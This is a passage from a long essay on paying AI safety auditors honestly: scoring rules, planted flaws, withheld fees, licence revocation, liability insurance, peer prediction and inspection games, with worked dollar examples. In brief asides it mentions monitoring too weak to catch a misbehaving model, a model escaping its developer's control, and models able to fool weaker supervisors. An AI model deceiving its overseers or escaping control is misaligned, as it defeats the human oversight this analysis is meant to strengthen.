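*Proxy Forecasting* proposes scoring experts on something that the payer can observe regardless of what it decides. For an audit, a fairly natural choice is whether a second team can reproduce the flaw on a copy of the unrepaired model that the developer has kept. This would work for a trick that gets past a safety filter, but less well for a warning that the company's monitoring is too weak to catch a model that starts misbehaving next year.

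### Flaws that stay hidden

Suppose that only 30% of flaws ever come to light, and that the payer assumes there was no flaw unless one does. An auditor that finds a flaw and reports it with certainty will then get the worst possible score 70% of the time. It would do best to state a probability of 30%, even if it were sure the flaw existed.

The payer could restore honesty by asking instead for the probability that a flaw will come to light, then dividing the answer by 0.3. But careful and idle auditors' forecasts would then be closer together, which weakens the reward for work, so *K* would have to rise from $7.1m to $79m. The payer would also have to know the 30% figure, which probably varies a good deal between crude and subtle flaws, and which the auditor may be better placed to judge.

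Hidden flaws do even more damage if the auditor has other reasons to care about the verdict. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that earlier work on forecasts for decisions assumed experts had no interest in which decision followed. If the developer still controls $6m of future contracts, an auditor who has found a flaw loses those contracts by reporting it, and loses $6.8m of accuracy pay by stating 2.2% instead. Honesty leaves the auditor $0.8m better off when the truth always comes out, but hiding the flaw pays better if more than about 6% of flaws stay hidden. Accuracy pay therefore works best alongside the lottery and the common fund, which remove the auditor's other reasons to please the developer.

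### Planted flaws

If real flaws are too rare to keep auditors working, the payer can add some. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies this for people who check an AI system's output, such as image labels. The employer can't see whether a checker puts in effort or simply accepts what the AI produced. As the AI gets better, accepting everything becomes nearly as accurate as checking it.

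Yin and colleagues prove that if the employer pays a checker in proportion to the number of right answers, the payment needed to keep the checker working grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. If the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes, the payment must be about ten times as large. More complex payment formulas may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer if it depends only on whether answers were right. Ordinary spot checks don't help, because the AI was right about most of the tasks that the employer would check.

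The same thing happens in the invented release if the payer rewards every correct verdict equally. An idle auditor who always passes the model is right 90% of the time and a careful one 98% of the time, so the reward has to be $6.25m. At a 1% flaw rate, it has to be $62.5m. In both cases, the payer hands it out after nearly every audit. The two bets avoid this growing bill because they pay far more for a correct warning than for a correct reassurance, but they still require a very large prize.

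Yin and colleagues propose that the employer insert wrong answers into a random share of tasks, which they call "sentinel" tasks, and pay the checker a bonus for each one corrected. The checker's incentive to work then depends on the share of planted errors and the size of the bonus, and no longer on how often the AI makes mistakes.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on two real data sets, an American opinion survey taken after the 2020 election and a collection of protein measurements. Combined with a method for choosing which items were most worth checking, it cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. But they simulated the checkers, using an assumed formula for how effort responds to pay. The experiments therefore show that the scheme saves money if people behave as the formula predicts, but they don't test whether people actually behave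 that way.

Suppose the fund plants one flaw in every audit in the invented release. A careful auditor finds it 80% of the time and an idle one never does, so a bonus of $625,000 for finding it covers the cost of the work. The bonus needed is the same whether real flaws occur in 10% of models or in 1%. Ten ordinary audits were too few to tell a careful auditor from an idle one, but three planted flaws would be enough, because a careful auditor would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

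Planted flaws discourage leniency too, provided the auditor can't tell them from real ones. When an auditor in this example finds a single flaw, there is at least a 90% chance that somebody planted it. Reporting it will very probably earn the bonus, and will annoy the developer only if the flaw is real. The number of planted flaws should vary, though, because an auditor who knew there was exactly one might stop looking after finding it.

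Making the planted flaws realistic is harder. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing its real mistakes, which are more difficult to recognise. An audit fund could reopen an old hole in a safety filter on a test copy of a model, switch off one monitoring system, or remove a required test from the records. It couldn't easily give a frontier model a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before. Auditors might then become good at finding the kinds of flaws people know how to plant and neglect the rest. The fund would also need the developer's help to insert most of these flaws, which would give the developer a chance to warn the auditor.

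### Holding back the fee, or suing the auditor

A payer that can't collect a large penalty from a small auditor can hold back part of the fee and pay it only if no missed flaw appears. In the invented release, an idle auditor saves $0.5m. If 30% of flaws come to light, idleness raises the chance of exposure by 2.4 percentage points per audit, so exposure has to cost the auditor about $21m to outweigh that saving.

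That is more than ten times the $2m fee for one audit. The payer could reach that amount by holding back $2m from each of 12 audits and cancelling the whole $24m if a missed flaw appeared in any of them. But even a careful auditor would have about a 7% chance of missing a flaw and losing the full $24m. It would want higher pay for taking that risk, and would still need money for salaries while it waited. A large consulting firm could manage this more easily than a nonprofit with 50 staff.

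Holding back pay can also discourage auditors from correcting themselves, because an auditor that discovers six months later that it missed something would forfeit the money by admitting it. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, found a similar trade-off in a model of rating agencies whose effort nobody can observe. The pay scheme that best motivated the agency also made it slow to acknowledge mistakes. A fund could let auditors keep part of the money if they reported their own errors before anybody else did.

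Legal liability would let the victims of a false pass recover money from the auditor. If the auditor is liable only for negligence, a court can examine what it did, so a careful but unlucky auditor may owe nothing, whereas a scoring rule would still penalize it.

However, a firm can't lose more than it owns. In the example, an auditor that signs without looking has a 3% chance of missing a flaw that later comes to light. If the auditor has $10m of assets, it expects to lose only $300,000, even if the damage is $1bn, and it saves $500,000 by not doing the work. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because it doesn't have the money to pay what a court orders.

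### Losing a licence

A regulator can take away an auditor's licence without having to collect any money. If the licence is worth more than about $21m in future profit, the risk of losing it should motivate the auditor as strongly as the held-back fees would.

The FRONTIER Act, the audit bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the regulator to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1bn of property. Because the test is whether protection was adequate, the regulator could act without waiting for harm, for example after a narrow escape or after another evaluator found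 the weakness.

An IVO keeps its licence if it shows that it reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the model failed because the developer didn't make them. This exception is sensible, since an auditor can't force a developer to act on its advice. It also means that an IVO doesn't have to hope for a disaster to prove its warning right.

But the exception doesn't cover a careful IVO that missed something, which happens with one flawed model in five in the invented release. The safest course for an IVO may be to list every weakness it can think of and recommend a fix for each, so that the report covers whatever fails later. The requirement to recommend adequate fixes limits this a little, because vague warnings wouldn't be enough. Still, a developer who received 200 recommendations might have trouble telling which ones mattered.

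The threat of revocation may also be less effective if there are only a few IVOs. Revoking one licence might leave several developers without an auditor qualified to examine biological risks, and an IVO that knew this could doubt that the regulator would revoke its licence.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, sees a deeper problem with relying on licences. To catch lenient IVOs, a government body would need enough expertise to question their technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If governments could reliably create such a body, they would have much less reason to hand the work to IVOs.

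Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the customer to a competitor. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an outside evaluator, who would then answer to a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires it to judge whether a model is safe.

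Suppose an insurer provides $500m of cover for the invented release, and any flaw that comes to light uses up all of it. If the insurer covers every model without an audit, it can expect $15m in claims per model. If it pays for a careful audit and refuses to cover models that fail, it can expect $3m. The audit costs $0.5m and saves $12m in claims, less the profit on the policies the insurer refuses. At a 1% flaw rate, it still saves $1.2m in claims. Insurance lets a company that can afford a $500m loss decide how thorough the audit should be, though it doesn't make rare flaws any easier to find.

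The insurer can't see how hard its auditor works any better than another payer could, so it would still need back-checks, planted flaws or something similar. But it would lose money by neglecting them, which is not obviously true of a regulator or a charity.

Weil draws much of his evidence from the history of product testing. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people a toaster might burn are mostly the people who bought it, so buyers want a strict test. An AI system may harm people who never bought or used it, in which case its customers have less reason to demand a strict test. He thinks the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to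 rate car safety, is a better model. Most states require drivers to insure against harm to others, so the insurers gain from accurate ratings.

Insurers may also pay for safety work that developers neglect. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours as well as its owner. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to. An insurer of several AI developers would gain in the same way from safety research that helped all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says that he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it.

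Several conditions have to hold for any of this to work. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if courts don't hold developers responsible for a kind of harm, the insurer has no reason to prevent it. The insurer also needs enough capital to pay claims. One with little capital could collect premiums for years on a badly underpriced policy and go bankrupt when the claim arrived, leaving it as judgment-proof as a small auditor.

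### Insurers who would rather not look

An insurer can avoid AI risk without inspecting anything, by refusing to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms that exclude AI. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re have agreed to offer, through Google Cloud, cover that expressly includes AI, but calls such arrangements exceptions. Trout adds that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy as much cover as they need, even for harms far smaller than the catastrophes experts worry about.

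Insurers that do offer cover may set a price without checking much. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames the retreat mainly on insurers' inability to see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. It says that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers needed to push customers to reduce risk, as well as to price it. Trout is more optimistic, saying that cyber insurers now continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second login step.

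Both accounts may be right, since a scan from outside can find an outdated server but can't show how a company responds to its own alarms. An AI insurer that relied on similar scans would learn something about a public model but very little about one the developer used only internally.

Insurers can also reduce their claims without reducing harm. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. This made the insurer less likely to pay, but its customer learned less about preventing the next attack. If AI insurers did the same, audits could become more accurate but less public. Trout would require disclosure and make developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody can prove negligence. Weil would also make insurers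 disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Weil's main answer to the shortage of insurance cover is to make it compulsory. He argues that developers have little reason to insure voluntarily against losses larger than they could pay. He thinks the system is working as it should if a developer can't afford the premium for a risky practice. He also points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, by charging more where they had little evidence. Developers could then lower their premiums by giving insurers more access, whereas at present they grant access as a favour.

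Compulsory insurance creates demand, but insurers don't have to sell it. If they all refused, the government would have to choose between stopping releases and waiving the requirement. To avoid this, Trout suggests that the government could more or less force insurers to join a shared pool, or developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of the mutual would have to pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a financial reason to want the others audited strictly. This should make it harder to capture than an audit fund run by developers.

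The nuclear industry uses both arrangements, and its insurers seem to have judged their risks fairly well with little data. By the 1970s, according to Trout, they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

### Catastrophes too large to insure

Weil cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, and he thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. No private insurer could pay that. An insurer with $10bn of capital loses the same $10bn whether the damage is $10bn or $16 trillion, so it has no financial reason to work harder to prevent the larger loss. Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

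He replies that many precautions protect against both kinds of loss. Better containment and closer monitoring would have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and would also help against a model that escaped its developer's control. This seems right for security failures, which should produce several small claims before a large one. It is less convincing for biological weapons. A model that helps with them might cause no claims until the first attack, and an insurer with good data on everyday losses would have learned little about that risk.

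Weil would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect, and he suggests additional financial measures to address those risks. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. The government could cover losses above some limit, as it does for terrorism. Courts could award extra damages after near misses, based on the disaster that almost happened. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

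Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that extra damages after near misses would work, because courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe. He proposes that the government insure developers against disasters and charge a fee for each large training run. Earlier government schemes priced risk crudely. The nuclear programme, for example, based its fees on a reactor's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower the fee by running the reactor more carefully. Trout wants the AI fee to reflect the actual risk, including what developers know privately about their models.

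Trout acknowledges that even a government couldn't pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it. But the fee is due before training starts, so it could influence developers even if nobody survived to make a claim. Somebody still has to estimate the risk, and if the disaster never happens, nothing will show whose estimate was right. Trout would survey experts, most of them with no stake in the answer, and pay them according to how their answers compared with those of the other experts.

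## Paying auditors for agreeing with one another

Trout's survey relied on a method economists call peer prediction. In an AI audit, the payer would give two auditors the same model and pay each according to how its report related to the other's. The payer could do this within weeks, even if the truth about the model never came out.

### Why paying for matching reports fails

Suppose two auditors separately examine each model. As in the invented release, 10% of models have a serious flaw, and a careful auditor flags 80% of those. Each auditor now also flags 5% of sound models by mistake, and the two auditors' mistakes are independent. Honest reports then match on 68% of flawed models and 90.5% of sound ones, or about 88% of all models.

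Two auditors who always report "clear" will match every time without doing any work. An auditor who always reports "clear" also matches an honest partner 87.5% of the time, less than one percentage point below a careful auditor's rate. A payer who rewarded matches would therefore have to offer about $67m per match to make $0.5m of work worthwhile.

Paying for matches can also punish an auditor for an honest finding. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller with an excellent record. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a payment for agreement would encourage the buyer to hide the bad experience. In the audit example, an auditor who flags a model has a 53% chance that the other auditor flagged it too, so an honest flag earns only slightly more on average than saying "clear".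 If only 5% of models had flaws, the chance would be 39%, and the auditor would earn more by saying "clear".

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues propose that the payer treat each auditor's report as a forecast of the other's. If the first auditor flags the model, the payer calculates a 53% chance that the second will flag it too. If the first auditor clears it, that chance is about 7%. The payer then scores the forecast against the second auditor's report, using a proper scoring rule such as the quadratic one.

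An auditor who has found a flaw believes the 53% figure, but the payer will use it only if the auditor reports the flaw. Under the quadratic rule, the auditor expects a squared error of 0.25 from reporting the flaw and 0.46 from hiding it. Honesty is still the better choice when only 5% of models have flaws.

The payer can multiply the payments until they outweigh the cost of the work or an outside interest in the verdict. If an auditor would lose $6m of future contracts by reporting a flaw, the payment would have to fall by about $28m for each unit of squared error.

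But this assumes that the other auditor is honest. If the auditor expects its partner to say "clear" regardless, perhaps because both want the developer's next contract, the payment meant to offset the conflict of interest makes it worse. Reporting the flaw would then cost the auditor $7.7m in peer-prediction pay as well as the $6m in contracts.

The payer also has to know the 53% and 7% figures, which depend on how common flaws are and how good the auditors are. Miller and colleagues would estimate such figures from past ratings. A shopping site has millions of past ratings, but AI auditing has very few.

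Auditors who know something about each other's abilities cause a further problem. Suppose a specialist finds a subtle biological danger that its partner, a generalist, has only a 10% chance of noticing. If the specialist reports the danger, the payer will score it as though it had forecast a 53% chance that the generalist would report it too. If it says "clear", the forecast will be taken as 7%, which is much closer to what the specialist believes. The scheme therefore pays the specialist to hide the kind of finding that justifies hiring a specialist. Pairing specialists with each other would help where there are enough of them.

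### Comparing more than two auditors

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of customers reviewing a plumber. A customer earns $2.62 if they and another customer both complain, $1.54 if both praise the plumber, and nothing if their reviews differ. With these payments, a customer who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but customers who all agree to complain earn $2.62 each.

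Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each review with several others and paying more when it agrees with all but one of them than when it agrees with all. Even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, so honest reviews will often include one that disagrees with the rest. A group whose members always say the same thing would miss the larger payment.

How well this works depends on what the reviewers can arrange among themselves. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) shows that no payment scheme can make honesty strictly better if all the reviewers can talk after seeing the work. Once a reviewer knows what everyone else will say, each possible report earns a known amount whether the plumber did well or badly, so the payments can't reward the truth in both cases. If the reviewers can only talk beforehand but can assign one another different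 reports, there will always be some set of uninformative reports that nobody gains by abandoning. The payer can at least try to make such arrangements pay some members less than honesty would.

If only some reviewers collude and the rest are honest, the payer can make honesty the best choice for every colluder, provided that the colluders make up no more than half of the group and don't share their earnings. In 5,000 randomly generated cases, the cost rose steeply once the payer tried to guard against colluding groups larger than a third of the reviewers.

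These limits are tight for AI audits. If two auditors examine a model, any collusion between them involves the whole group. With three auditors, a third of the group is one auditor, so the cheaper range does not protect against even two colluding. Each extra auditor also costs $0.5m.

Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until everyone has reported, then choosing at random which reports to compare, which makes collusion harder to organise. They also show how to keep the total payment fixed, so that one reviewer's gain is another's loss. Auditors couldn't then raise their combined pay by all saying "clear", but each would still save $0.5m by not doing the work.

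### The trick-or-treat experiment

For *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), nearly 2,000 online workers played a game based on Halloween. A group of children visits one of two houses, without knowing which. One gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Otherwise, they give out gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child according to what the others claimed.

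The players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the group's earlier claims. Most played 20 rounds. In the first version, matching claims of M&M's paid $1.50 and matching claims of gummy bears paid $1.20. If everybody was honest, a player could expect $0.91 per round. By the end, all the players in about 46% of groups were claiming M&M's whatever they had received, and only about 5% of groups had settled on honesty. When both kinds of match paid the same, 36% of groups settled on claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet.

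Two further versions used groups of four and paid more for agreeing with most of the group than with all of it, much as Jurca and Faltings recommend. These versions nearly eliminated unanimous false claims, but no group settled on honesty. In one version, more than half the players seemed to choose their claims almost at random, possibly because the payment table confused them.

Other participants played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. Peer prediction therefore produced less honesty than paying people the same amount whatever they said.

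This is limited evidence for paying auditors flat fees, because telling the truth in the game took no work. Each player could see the sweet, whereas an honest audit costs $0.5m. *Trick or Treat* suggests that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty costs much more than the alternative. It also describes an encouraging earlier result, in which psychologists taking an anonymous survey admitted to more questionable research practices when the researchers used Bayesian truth serum, a related method that asks people for their own answers and for a prediction of everyone else's. The extra admissions don't prove that the psychologists were more honest, but few people would confess to misconduct they hadn't committed.

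Still, within 20 rounds, strangers who couldn't talk to each other found a way to agree that conveyed no information. AI evaluators often know each other and could probably find one faster.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, looked for a way to reward effort when the payer can see neither the truth nor how hard anyone has worked. Their method compares two people's answers across several tasks. For audits with two possible verdicts, one form of the score is

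*M* − [*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)].

*M* is 1 if the auditors give the same verdict on the same model and 0 if they don't. The first auditor flags a share *a* of other models and the second flags a share *b*, so the part in brackets is how often their verdicts would match if the payer compared their reports on different models.

Careful auditors in the example each flag 12.5% of models. Their verdicts on the same model match 88.3% of the time, and their verdicts on different models would match 78.1% of the time, so their average score is the difference, about 0.10. Two auditors who always say "clear" match 100% of the time in both cases and score zero. An auditor who flags models at random also averages zero.

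The payer would have to offer about $4.9m per point to cover the cost of careful work. At a 1% flaw rate, the average score for careful work falls to 0.011 and the required payment rises to about $45m per point, so rare flaws are as much of a problem here as for scoring rules.

Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues extended the method to more than two possible answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). They proved that no other stable pattern of reporting pays more than honesty, and that reporting without looking pays strictly less. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the payer needs to know only which answers tend to occur together, not the exact probabilities. For example, the payer needs to know whether one auditor's "moderate" makes another's "serious" more likely. With enough tasks, the payer can estimate this from the reports.

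AI auditors will never produce many verdicts on whole models. By contrast, *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* could simulate several schemes on three million assessments from an online course platform. But one audit can involve thousands of smaller judgements. For example, a payer could give two auditors the same 1,000 transcripts of a model at work and ask which show misbehaviour. Peer prediction probably suits this task better than deciding whether a model is fit for release.

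### Auditors who use the same AI grader

Reading transcripts is also the work that auditors are most likely to hand over to an AI system. The proof that honest auditors earn the most assumes that each auditor has only one source of information about each item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that people marking essays can also see an essay's length and spelling mistakes at a glance. If everyone marks by length, their marks will agree closely.

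They prove that a payer who knows only the reports can't rule this out. Some signal that takes little effort to observe could follow the same pattern as honest judgements, whatever that pattern is, and the payer couldn't tell the two apart. The markers would then earn at least as much by reporting that signal, with less work.

Suppose 10% of the transcripts show misbehaviour and the auditors are as accurate as before. They can also use an AI grader that catches half of the misbehaviour and flags 5% of the harmless transcripts.

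| What both auditors do | Match on the same transcript | Match across different transcripts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 88.3% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Always say "clear" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Copy the same AI grader | 100% | 82.8% | 0.17 |
| Flag every transcript with an even number of words | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Auditors earn 70% more by copying the grader than by reading carefully, although copying misses half the misbehaviour. Counting words earns nearly five times as much. A payer would soon notice auditors who flagged half of everything, but copied reports would look ordinary.

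The auditors don't need to conspire for this to happen. Each may choose the best grader on the market and believe that it works. If one auditor copies the grader while the other reads carefully, they each score only 0.06, because their mistakes no longer match. The careful auditor could nearly triple its score by switching to the grader. Auditors who are short of time, as the Hugging Face investigators were, may well copy the grader without even thinking about the payment.

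A payer who knew which grader the auditors used could run it first and compare agreement only among transcripts to which it gave the same answer. Copying would then score zero, because an auditor who copied the grader would give the same answer to every transcript in the group. Careful auditors would still score about 0.08 on average. But the payer would have to know about every grader in use, and different graders may make many of the same mistakes if developers trained them on similar data.

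### Checking some of the answers

The payer could instead ask a trusted team to check some of the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two schemes that pay people according to the check when their work is checked. For unchecked work, one pays by peer prediction and the other pays a flat amount. Under fairly natural assumptions, the flat-payment scheme needed no more checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined, and it made honesty the best choice regardless of what anyone else did.

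In the transcript example, suppose a point of score is worth $20m and the trusted team is as accurate as a careful auditor. When the team checks an audit, careful reading scores 0.10 and copying the grader scores 0.06, so careful reading earns about $0.8m more. If the payer pays a flat amount for unchecked audits, it has to check about 62% of all audits for the expected gain to cover the $0.5m cost of careful work. If it instead uses peer prediction for unchecked audits and the other auditor copies the grader, careful reading earns about $2.2m less than copying on each unchecked audit. The payer then has to check about 90% of all audits to make an auditor stop copying.

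The proof leaves out the cost of the payments, which is reasonable for a teacher handing out marks but less so for someone paying auditors. It also assumes the payer can find trusted checkers. A teacher has teaching assistants, and the flat-payment method worked well over three years in a large class, but an audit fund would have to rely on back-checks or planted flaws.

Comparing auditors' reports can still be useful if their pay doesn't depend on whether they agree. When two auditors disagree about a transcript, at least one is wrong, so it is a good candidate for review by an expensive checker. The checker should also review some transcripts on which they agree, to catch mistakes both auditors make because they use the same grader.

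### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a method for scoring models that may be more capable than the people or systems judging them, and could therefore fool them. One model answers a question. A second, called the expert, tries to predict a third model's answer, and the first model earns a higher score the more its answer improves that prediction. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. The paper reports that the method is effective and resists deception.

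The method ranks models against one another, so a good score doesn't show that a model is safe. The models also have no contracts to lose, so they are a poor test of how the method would work on auditors. And if all the models have learned the same false belief, an answer that repeats it will help the expert predict the other models' answers.

A similar method might let a payer compare long written audits, which the simpler schemes can't do because they need a fixed set of answers. A language model could measure how much one auditor's report helped it predict another's. The payer would first have to show the model the developer's own safety documents, since otherwise an auditor could score well just by paraphrasing them.

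## Rewarding the auditor and the developer together

The schemes described so far pay only the auditor and treat the number of flawed models as fixed. But a developer can reduce flaws by doing more safety work, and it can help or hinder the auditor. A regulator might therefore do better by setting rewards and penalties for both the auditor and the developer.

The regulator can set the two parties' rewards against each other, so that the auditor earns a bounty for each violation it catches and the developer pays a penalty. Alternatively, it can reward both if the audit proves right. It can also offer lighter penalties or legal protection to a developer that discloses a flaw before anyone else finds it.

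### The inspection game

The standard model of opposed rewards is the inspection game. The developer decides whether to break a rule and the auditor decides whether to check, each without knowing the other's choice.

Suppose a developer can save $4m by skipping the safety testing required before each release. An audit costs the auditor $0.5m and catches 80% of violations. For each violation caught, the auditor earns $2m and the developer loses $20m.

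Neither side can settle on one choice. If the developer always does the testing, the auditor has nothing to catch and stops checking, which removes the developer's reason to test. If the developer always skips the testing, auditing becomes worthwhile again, and a developer audited every time would expect to lose $16m to save $4m. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, both act unpredictably.

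The auditor will sometimes check and sometimes not only if an audit earns exactly what it costs on average. If the developer violates the rule with probability *v* and the bounty is *B*, this means

0.8 × *v* × *B* = $0.5m.

*v* is about 31% with a $2m bounty and about 6% with a $10m bounty. Similarly, the developer is indifferent only if its expected penalty equals the $4m it saves. If the auditor checks a share *a* of releases, this means 0.8 × *a* × $20m = $4m, so *a* is 25%.

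| Bounty | Penalty | Releases with a violation | Releases audited | Releases with an uncaught violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $20m | 31% | 25% | 25% |
| $2m | $40m | 31% | 12.5% | 28% |
| $10m | $20m | 6% | 25% | 5% |
| $10m | $40m | 6% | 12.5% | 6% |

Doubling the penalty halves the amount of auditing and leaves the violation rate unchanged, so slightly more violations go uncaught. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only what the other side does. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) reports that George Tsebelis used the result in 1989 to argue that economic reasoning about law enforcement is unlikely to give clear-cut predictions.

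The penalty still has to be at least $5m, because below that the developer would skip the testing even if it were certain of an audit. The larger bounty costs the payer the same on average, $125,000 per release, because the auditor collects the $10m a fifth as often.

These results assume that each side knows how often the other cheats or checks. A developer that releases a few models a year could hardly notice that the audit rate had fallen from 25% to 12.5%, so a heavier penalty may deter more in practice than in the model.

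A bounty also tempts the auditor to report violations that never happened. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler compared rewarding enforcers for success, which they preferred, with penalising them for weak enforcement. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) applies both approaches to police officers and finds that stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce false convictions but can increase crime. Penalties that are too weak also increase crime, because they lead to careless investigations.

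Suppose a careful auditor wrongly accuses 5% of compliant developers and has to pay $5m each time. Auditing becomes less attractive, so with a $2m bounty the violation rate rises from 31% to about 41%. But if false accusations cost the auditor nothing, it could accuse every developer. Developers would then pay the penalty whether or not they had done the testing, so they would have no reason to do it.

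### Bounty pay and vigilant pay

A developer can often tell when an audit is coming, especially if the auditor works in its offices. Andreozzi shows that if the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations.

Suppose the auditor in the example can announce how often it will check. At 26%, the developer complies, and the auditor pays for audits that catch nothing. At 24%, the developer skips the testing every time, and a $2m bounty leaves the auditor with an average profit of $264,000 per release. The auditor therefore does best by checking slightly too rarely to deter the developer, and a larger bounty makes this more profitable.

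Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found a similar problem in *Both eyes open*, which models the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose. In their model, AI companies race to bring a product to market, and skipping safety precautions makes them faster. Private regulators first decide whether to invest in good methods of detecting unsafe work. The companies see how much the regulators have invested, then decide how safely to behave.

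Suppose that good methods cost a regulator $0.5m and the government offers $0.6m, the same proportions as in their main example. If the $0.6m is a bounty for catching an unsafe company, a regulator that invests frightens the companies into behaving safely, so it catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses its $0.5m. It would lose nothing by not investing, so no regulator invests and the companies stay unsafe.

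Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" pay instead. The regulator receives the $0.6m whether or not it catches anyone, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. A regulator that invests deters the companies, keeps the payment and comes out $0.1m ahead, while one that doesn't invest ends up with nothing.

This part of the argument is a proof that works backwards from how the companies would respond to each kind of regulator. Bova and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 50 regulators and 50 companies copied successful peers and occasionally tried something new. With bounties, the companies behaved as though there were no regulators. With vigilant pay, many regulators invested where safety was worth the delay, and unsafe behaviour fell. But some regulators became complacent once the companies behaved safely, and very generous pay made regulators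 slow down projects that carried little risk.

The simulated bounty was also rather small. In the example, a regulator with good methods catches 60% of unsafe companies, so a $0.6m bounty would earn it only $0.36m even if every company were unsafe. A larger bounty would cover the cost of investing when there were violations to catch, but it still wouldn't pay a regulator for deterring violations.

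Vigilant pay seems a better fit for AI than a bounty, because an auditor's main achievement may be to deter violations. But somebody has to discover what the auditor missed. If only 30% of missed violations come to light, an idle regulator keeps its payment 70% of the time, and the payment has to exceed $1.67m to make a $0.5m investment worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself. Weil raises a similar objection to licensed IVOs, which is that a government able to do this well has less need of them.

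Planted flaws could make bounties work better, because they give the auditor something to find even when the developer complies.

Some bounties are less obvious. Bova and colleagues point out that rating regulators by how many unsafe companies they expose would create one. AI evaluators that attract donors by publishing striking failures may feel a similar pressure to find them, though a reputation for accuracy should counteract it.

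### Giving both sides a common reward

Opposed rewards give a developer that has broken the rules a reason to keep evidence from the auditor. In the inspection game, if poor access reduces the auditor's detection rate from 80% to 40%, the violation rate with a $2m bounty doubles to 62.5%. If the detection rate falls below 25%, auditing stops, because the expected bounty no longer covers the cost of an audit even if the developer always breaks the rules.

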